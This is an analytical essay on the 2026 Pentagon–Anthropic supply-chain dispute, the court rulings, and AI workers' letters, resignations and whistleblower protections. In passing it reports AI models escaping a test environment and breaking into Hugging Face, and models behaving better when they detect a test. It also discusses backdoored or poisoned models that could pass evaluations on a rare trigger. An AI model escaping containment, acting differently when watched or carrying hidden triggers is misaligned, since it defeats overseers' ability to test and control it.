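Google's staff could not stop the classified contract of April 2026, but Pentagon officials had been saying since February that they could not rely on AI companies whose leaders or employees might object to military work. They feared that staff might push a supplier to withdraw, as Google's had in 2018, or that a company might object to a particular operation. They also feared that a single developer might tamper with a model, or that foreign governments might put pressure on a company's foreign employees. Most of the public statements come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The evidence for them is weak in places, and much of it became public only because Anthropic sued.

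### A supplier that withdraws

The Pentagon had worried about employee activism since Maven, which is why it commissioned RAND's survey. In 2026, though, reporters raised the subject more openly than officials did. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* suggested in February that Google and OpenAI might fear a revolt by their engineers like the one in 2018. A senior official was nevertheless confident that both companies would accept "all lawful use".

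Michael came closest to voicing the fear himself in March, when he said on the *All-In* podcast that he wanted "a reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomous weapons, someone "who's not going to wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In May a government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in Washington that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported. Both were talking about Anthropic as a company, and neither mentioned its employees. But staff are an obvious source of new red lines, and OpenAI's staff had just helped to get a surveillance clause rewritten over a weekend.

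Past disputes only partly support this fear. Google kept working on Maven for nine months after announcing its withdrawal, which gave the Pentagon time to find a replacement. In 2026 neither Google nor OpenAI withdrew, despite the letters and resignations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amodei's stance had won the support of Anthropic's employees and could help the company recruit. Such support may make it harder for a chief executive to give in to the Pentagon, which is a problem for its negotiators, but it does not leave troops without a system they are already using.

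### An objection to an operation

The question that Anthropic asked Palantir after the January raid on Venezuela worried Michael much more. According to Fortune (2026), a senior Anthropic official reportedly asked it, and the Palantir executive who received it took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concerns to any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Ma reported that Michael told the podcast he went to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized how much they depended on one supplier.

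The lawsuits did little to clarify what the official had meant. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. In a declaration of March 17, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether using Claude in an operation was proper. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

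The D.C. Circuit, Washington's federal appeals court, described what was almost certainly the same episode in a way that favored the Pentagon. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court called it a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the operation, and accepted that it had left the Pentagon unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Amodei's assurance should have removed most of the doubt about that operation, but it did not cover later ones.

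Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025 gave him a better argument. In a second declaration, dated March 24, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. On the podcast he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that gave the United States only 90 seconds to respond, which is too little time to call a supplier for permission. If his account of the meeting is right, Anthropic would have had something close to a veto in an emergency.

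Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael's own account also weakens the point, because he said Anthropic agreed to an exception when he raised the missile example, and to another for drone swarms. He objected to having to ask, saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. This is a reasonable complaint about negotiating exceptions one at a time, but it does not show that Anthropic would have interfered with a missile defense system it had already agreed to support.

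The only refusals that Lin's order describes happened at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit still considered it significant that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

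### A developer who tampers with a model

On the podcast, Michael also imagined a rogue developer who could "poison the model" so that it became useless to the military, made things up on purpose or ignored instructions. He gave no example of anyone trying this. His March 2 memo, the government's main justification for the designation, had made a similar accusation against the company as a whole. It said Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

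These are different risks. A rogue developer would deceive the employer as well as the customer, so the company's politics would matter little, and punishing one company would not make the others' models safer. The Pentagon would need to know how each supplier controls access to its training data and reviews its employees' work, and it could put those requirements in every contract.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model after delivery. Its chief science officer and its head of public sector work gave sworn statements, which the government did not rebut:

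- A deployed Claude model is static and does not change on its own.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems.
- It cannot see the prompts that military users type.
- It can change a model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. By March 24 he was writing only about the risk in updates, and the government later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The government was now worried that Anthropic might deliver a new version that someone had already sabotaged.

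The worry about updates is more plausible. Tests reveal only the behavior their prompts trigger, so a model trained to misbehave in response to a rare phrase could pass. But the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Lin wrote that the remaining concern was "trust".

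### Pressure on foreign employees

In his March 17 declaration, Michael also raised the possibility of foreign governments pressuring AI lab employees who are their citizens. Spies do recruit people this way, and even a loyal engineer with family abroad can be vulnerable. But this is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic. Google's AI staff are just as international, and one of its main laboratories is in London, yet the Pentagon signed a classified contract with Google a month later.

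The timing also counts against it. Michael wrote the declaration two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, and the objections in the parts of the March 2 memo that Lin quotes are to Anthropic's contract terms, its public statements and the questions its leaders asked. Before that, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. Lin found that the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2.

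If officials want to reduce this risk, they can limit who works on the government's version of a model. Suspecting foreign employees in general could do the government much more harm, because so many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. It would also make foreign staff, who may already be wary because of their visas, less likely to sign letters.

### The price of Anthropic's defense

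Anthropic's evidence that it could not interfere also showed how little it could do to enforce its red lines. The government's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything. Lin described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". In February, Axios had quoted one source who said Anthropic could see enough to be confident its policies were followed and another who doubted it, and Anthropic's sworn evidence supports the second.

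Staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to adopt the same red lines. No company could check whether such promises were being kept on a classified network, but a promise could still give an officer a reason to say no.

Anthropic can influence what a delivered model will do only by training it beforehand. It trains Claude on written principles it calls a constitution, and some refusals come from that training. The D.C. Circuit based its decision on this.

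### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage and similar acts, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
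| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin had temporarily blocked the first designation in March. In August she set it aside for good, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about how it might affect them.

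Several facts led Lin to conclude that the government was retaliating for speech. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei published his refusal. The undersecretary for intelligence should have written the required risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here."

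Lin also cited the AI employees' brief as evidence that the government's actions chilled speech. The government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably did not change the outcome on it. She also made clear that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more interested in the next model, saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today".

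Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Neomi Rao joined. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas read it more neutrally, and held that a supplier manipulates a product by training it not to do certain things, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But because the company could enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

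Because the laws differ, both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, and the majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusion on that question. But the courts disagree about motive. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company's leaders had criticized military uses of AI. The majority thought this showed that officials had not minded the criticism, while Lin thought it showed that they never really feared sabotage, since they would be unlikely to seek a deal with a saboteur, and that the public punishment had a separate purpose.

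Lin's explanation fits the broad measures better, because banning commercial dealings unrelated to the military does not protect any military system. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower designation it was reviewing, because the Pentagon wanted the contract term and had spent months asking for it. Even so, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead. Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over checking each use of Claude. He also doubted that the designation had done Anthropic much harm, since its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

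Taken literally, the majority's reading covers a great deal of ordinary business. According to the same article, a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk. At AI labs, the reading also covers the daily work of the researchers who decide what a model should refuse. A safety researcher could once think of that work as making a product more reliable, but since September the Pentagon has been able to treat it as a reason to exclude her employer. Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors will have to choose between meeting the defense secretary's demands and risking a national security label.

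The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was possible because Amodei refused in public. If the next company refuses in private, staff at other companies may not know there is anyone to support.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats Congress had in mind. The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal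 question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' military work, but other agencies may still buy it.

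### Several suppliers and one standard

Because of these concerns, the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause from every AI supplier and brought more companies onto its classified networks.

Michael's account mixes the Pentagon's demand for an "all lawful use" clause with the inquiry to Palantir, but the demand came first. He took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and says he began demanding the clause after three months of arguing over exceptions. Anthropic says the demand came in September. Both dates are before the raid on Venezuela, so the later inquiry to Palantir cannot have caused the demand. Hegseth's January 9 memo made the clause standard for all AI contracts within days of the raid, but it applied a position the Pentagon had already taken.

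The raid helps explain the rush for more suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified use, where the clause hardly mattered because people mostly made slides. Claude had been the only model available on classified networks. Michael wanted all the companies on the same terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". One official admitted to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three.

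OpenAI got a firmer clause on surveillance than Google did, so a supplier could still negotiate, at least while the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude.

Staff pressure is less effective when the Pentagon has several suppliers. Suppose staff at each of four companies have an 80% chance of getting their employer to refuse some use, and each company decides independently. With one supplier, the Pentagon fails to get that use 80% of the time. With four, all of them refuse only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the chance at each company is 50%, the figure falls to 6%. Solidarity would raise the chance that all four refuse, because their decisions would no longer be independent, but that chance is zero if even one supplier accepts every lawful use, as xAI did.

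The "any lawful use" clause reduces staff influence in another way. When a company's own usage policy limits what the military may do, employees can press their managers to tighten it. Under the clause, Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own rules set the limits, and an engineer at Google has no more say over those than any other citizen, or less if she is not a citizen.

But having several suppliers helps the Pentagon only if they are good substitutes, and a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the designation. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, and senior White House officials were soon discussing with Amodei how the government could use it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part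 of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. A company with a clearly better model still has bargaining power even when the Pentagon has other suppliers, and so do the people who can build such a model.

### Who should decide

An argument about democracy underlies these disputes. Voters choose a president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress makes the laws that both must follow, but nobody elects Amodei or Google's engineers. If they can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, they have taken a power that belongs to the public. Michael made the point crudely when he posted that Amodei wanted "to personally control the US Military".

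Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gave a more careful version of the argument. He wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, while 15 supported Anthropic. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

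Anthropic largely agreed with the principle. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it did not like Anthropic's terms. A government's legal right to use a weapon does not oblige anyone to build it, and a supplier that says in advance what its product is not for has not taken control of military decisions. Thayer's complaint would be strong against a company that hid its limits or introduced them once the military depended on it. But Anthropic's military contracts had included both red lines from the beginning, and the Pentagon worked with them for about two years before it moved to change the terms.

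A company's freedom to refuse doesn't settle whether its limits are wise, which depends partly on what the law already covers. The Pentagon's case is strongest if the law already forbids what Anthropic feared, because the red lines would then add only a private company's interpretation of it. The law leaves a good deal open on surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology told the D.C. Circuit that government agencies already hold vast amounts of sensitive data, that AI could use this data to profile people, and that existing law does not adequately protect against this (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Amodei had made much the same argument when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

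Michael gave some support to this fear when he complained on the podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system". The Pentagon's spokesman had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. Both statements can be true if officials do not consider bulk collection of public information to be surveillance, but many Americans would.

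There is even less law on autonomous weapons. The main American limit is the Pentagon's own policy, which the department can rewrite, so "lawful" use largely means whatever the Pentagon currently allows. A defender of democratic authority can reply that Congress should fix this, and that its failure to act does not give engineers the right to legislate. That is a good argument for a statute, but a weaker one for requiring suppliers to drop their limits before Congress has passed one, especially on classified networks, where voters cannot see what the government is doing.

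Elections also cannot settle the technical question of how reliable a weapon is. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who had called Anthropic's red lines reasonable, wrote on LinkedIn that it was "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. An elected government may decide to accept the risk of an unreliable weapon, but it needs the people who build the system to tell it how unreliable the system is. Punishing a company for saying this in public makes such warnings less likely.

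Other former officials besides Shanahan also supported Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company within days of the lawsuit, and the former defense secretary Leon Panetta joined another. Civilian appointees and their lawyers made the Pentagon's public case, while serving officers appear to have stayed out of it, as military custom expects. Retired officers can speak freely but no longer plan operations, so their support does not show what commanders who rely on Claude would say.

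The charge that AI workers' campaigns are undemocratic becomes harder to answer as solidarity among them grows. The best reply is that the Pentagon can go to another company when one refuses, which frustrates the staff but makes it a stretch to call their refusal a veto. If staff at every capable company refused together, a few thousand people, many of them not American citizens, could keep a lawful capability from an elected government.

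Supporters of a joint refusal would then need another answer. They could say that the government is free to hire its own researchers or to persuade Congress to compel the companies to help. Hegseth had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to compel such help. Compulsion would be harsh, but the government would have to defend it openly in court, and Congress could change the law if voters objected.

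## Staff letters and resignations over AI safety, 2024 to 2026

In the disputes over Maven, Nimbus and the Pentagon's contract terms, staff objected to a customer. Since 2024, staff of rival companies have also campaigned together over the dangers of AI itself. They have mostly addressed governments, because a company that stops building a dangerous system does little good if its competitors continue. In 2024 these staff criticized their employers or openly contradicted them. By July 2026 some of their managers were signing with them, so a long list of signatures had become weaker evidence of a norm.

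### The letters of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, had refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Within a week Altman said the clause embarrassed him, and OpenAI released former employees from their promises. Former staff deserve much of the credit because they gave reporters the story, but the clause was also hard to defend in public and easy to drop.

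On June 4, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that the companies knew much more about the risks of their systems than they had to disclose, and that staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. Existing whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks. The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

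- never to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not take up the last demand, which would have let employees decide when to break confidentiality.

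In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Current employees of the three opposing companies who signed were therefore contradicting their employers on pending legislation, which makes their signatures better evidence of a professional norm than most of those collected in 2026.

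Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. The staff had no visible effect on his decision. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had warned her Google colleagues about the publicity Maven would bring. The group recommended protecting whistleblowers, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, that does so for some employees.

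### The petition of July 2026

The next joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers feared something larger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, each generation perhaps faster than the last, while the systems' goals drift from what their developers intended.

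The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole field together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "pace the frontier of automated AI development".

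The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the ability to arrange a pause, not a pause itself. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called the petition progress but said it understated the danger. He would have written "stop" where the signers wrote "buy time". Mowshowitz largely shares his view of the danger but defended the wording, because many of the signers would not have signed a petition that said "stop".

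The petition describes the undercutting problem from the managers' side. In February, staff feared that their employer would take a contract a rival had refused. In July, managers said they might want to hold back but could not do so alone. Competitors who privately agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, but American courts allow them to lobby the government together, which is a practical reason to send such a request to Washington.

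Andrew Trask compared the names listed on the first evening with each company's employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his count. The Meta figure below comes from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved the same day. The last column gives the number of people who had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter open only to Google and OpenAI staff, by February 28.

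| Company | Signers, July 28 | Share of staff | Most senior signers | February letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; several co-founders | Not eligible |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | 93 |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety | 573 |
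| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist | Not eligible |

A few other signers worked at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller firms. Trask divided all of Google's signers by DeepMind's staff alone, so the Google percentage is too high for DeepMind and far too high for Google as a whole. Willison reported that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2 and that Ilya Sutskever, by then at his own company, had also signed.

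Nearly four times as many OpenAI staff signed in July as in February, but only about a third as many Google staff did. Google could not have caught up later, since its total would have stayed below 430 even if every name added by August 2 had been Google's. The two companies' managers had taken different positions. OpenAI publicly endorsed the July petition, and its chief scientist's name was near the top of the list, whereas in February OpenAI had taken the contract that its signers were worried about. The OpenAI figures suggest that staff sign much more readily when their employer approves, and only about a quarter of the July signers stayed anonymous, compared with half in February. Google staff who objected to military work may also have cared less about self-improving AI.

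Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and had already discussed pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On June 4, Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism, and Amodei had argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that same month. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) places the petition among a series of position papers that company leaders published within days of each other, including one by Amodei the day before.

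Critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products had become. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he agreed with the statement and believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right, and two of the signers, Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin, had already shown independence by publicly criticizing OpenAI's Pentagon contract. But sincere people can sign a statement that requires no sacrifice, so their signatures don't show that a norm of solidarity would hold when one is required.

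A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, whereas these signers were trying to move a government that owed them nothing and disliked ceding decisions to international bodies. The reader's point was that staff can threaten to stop working for Altman but have no similar leverage over the president.

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but officials had not disclosed its contents, Fortune (2026) reported. The petition did not cause the framework, which came from an executive order of June 2 and which the companies had sent in edits to in late July. State legislators were more receptive to the petition. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately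 on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", in a letter published through the New York State Assembly (2026). However, these lawmakers had no power to arrange the international effort that the petition's signers wanted.

### Coxon, Robinson and Bengio

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, is listed among the 1,134 names on akrolsmir's copy. About six weeks later he resigned in a post on X, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly", in reference to Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His post received more than 115 million views within days.

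He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government action or a joint slowdown (Insider.gr, *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*). He asked other researchers to "call for different conditions", which might mean pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

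Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would do later. His protest is more credible as a matter of conscience because he gave up money and did not exaggerate what he had seen, but he had no misconduct to expose.

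Two colleagues backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop alone.

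At least ten people, several of them executives, had already left AI companies over such fears by June 2025, according to an Axios count reported in Holod's *СМИ* (2025). Many went to another AI company. Jan Leike quit as co-leader of OpenAI's alignment team in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. He moved to Anthropic and signed the 2026 petition there. Coxon, by contrast, left the industry.

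By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions an unnamed former OpenAI safety employee, almost certainly Robinson, who wanted the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers try to ensure that no single failure causes a disaster. Robinson could criticize OpenAI's procedures from experience because he had seen how it assessed its models, whereas Coxon mainly objected to the race.

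On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He had endorsed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, which assumed that staff would stay at their companies and speak up. No mass departure followed. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who had signed the July petition, left Google that month, but mainly over its military contracts.

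### Staying or leaving

People who stay usually argue that someone else would do the job, perhaps with less care. This is the undercutting problem applied to one person's labor. The argument is strong for a researcher the company could replace in a week. It is weaker for the few who are harder to replace, and weaker still if many leave together, because the company then loses people faster than it can replace them.

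The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slows his former employer a little, if at all. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company keeps building with one fewer person checking the result. Bengio addressed people who care most about safety, many of whom do safety work. If they were the only ones to follow his advice, the companies would be left with staff who worry less, and Hirschman's warning that the best critics leave first would apply. A defender of Bengio's advice can answer that safety staff make the companies look more responsible than they are, as critics of Star Wars once said of universities. The strength of that argument depends on how much safety work reduces the danger, and even Hubinger thought Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

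Insiders also know things that outsiders don't. Models may behave better than usual when they detect signs of a test, which Coxon called "just a daily fact" of working with them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told company leaders, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Employees who resign can describe what they saw, but their knowledge goes out of date within months, and they can no longer object in the meetings where managers make decisions.

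OpenAI is the best example of why staff might stay rather than resign. On September 28 it said it had delayed its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety and a signer of the July petition, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI shelved it and released a successor in November. Jain and her colleagues had enough authority in their jobs that they did not need a petition. If they had all resigned in August, someone else would have judged the test results, possibly less strictly.

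But staying also changes people's interests. Anthropic's listing in November turned its employees' shares into money they could expect to spend, and it is harder to call for a halt that would make you poorer. Staff at both companies were uneasy anyway. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some thought the problems were fixable, others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, and several worried that executives would put profit first. Uneasy staff might do more by staying and refusing particular work together than by leaving one at a time, but no report describes anyone organizing that.

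Job candidates can influence companies too. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He said other companies almost always became more interested in a practice once a few recruits had done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but suspected that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals. Amodei also benefits from this theory, since it presents his own recruiting as a service to the industry. Still, candidates give up much less by explaining why they turned a company down than employees do by resigning.

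### What the law protects

Both choices depend partly on what an employee may legally say. Labor law gives little protection to staff who campaign against their company's products, as Microsoft's protesters found, and whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of reports made to certain people.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
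| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US (2002) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud on investors | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act, Britain (1998) | Workers generally | Lawbreaking, or danger to health and safety | Employer or regulator; the press only under strict conditions |
| EU whistleblower directive (for the AI Act, from August 2026) | People who work for companies the EU's rules cover | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
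| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (introduced in Congress in May 2025) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related violations, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, supervisors |

SB 53 partly meets the demands of the Right to Warn letter. Developers may not use contracts to stop protected reports, and the largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs include managing safety risks, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered all employees and some contractors. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming if she has no such duty. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53 to the authorities.

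These laws would have done little for Coxon. He worked in pretraining, spoke to the public, and complained that competition would eventually make companies cut corners, which no statute treats as a specific danger. The fourth demand of 2024, protection for staff who publish confidential information after other ways of raising a concern have failed, has not become law in the United States. Grassley's bill, the last in the table, comes closest to filling the other gaps because it would cover dangers that involve no crime and would stop employers from making staff sign away their rights.

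Anthropic's listing gave its staff a new and largely unintended protection. The company warned investors about existential risk in its prospectus, and it makes many public statements about its safety work. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report such a statement because they reasonably believe it misleads shareholders. OpenAI had not yet listed, so its staff lacked this protection, although securities rules already barred private companies from stopping people from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from contacting the SEC.

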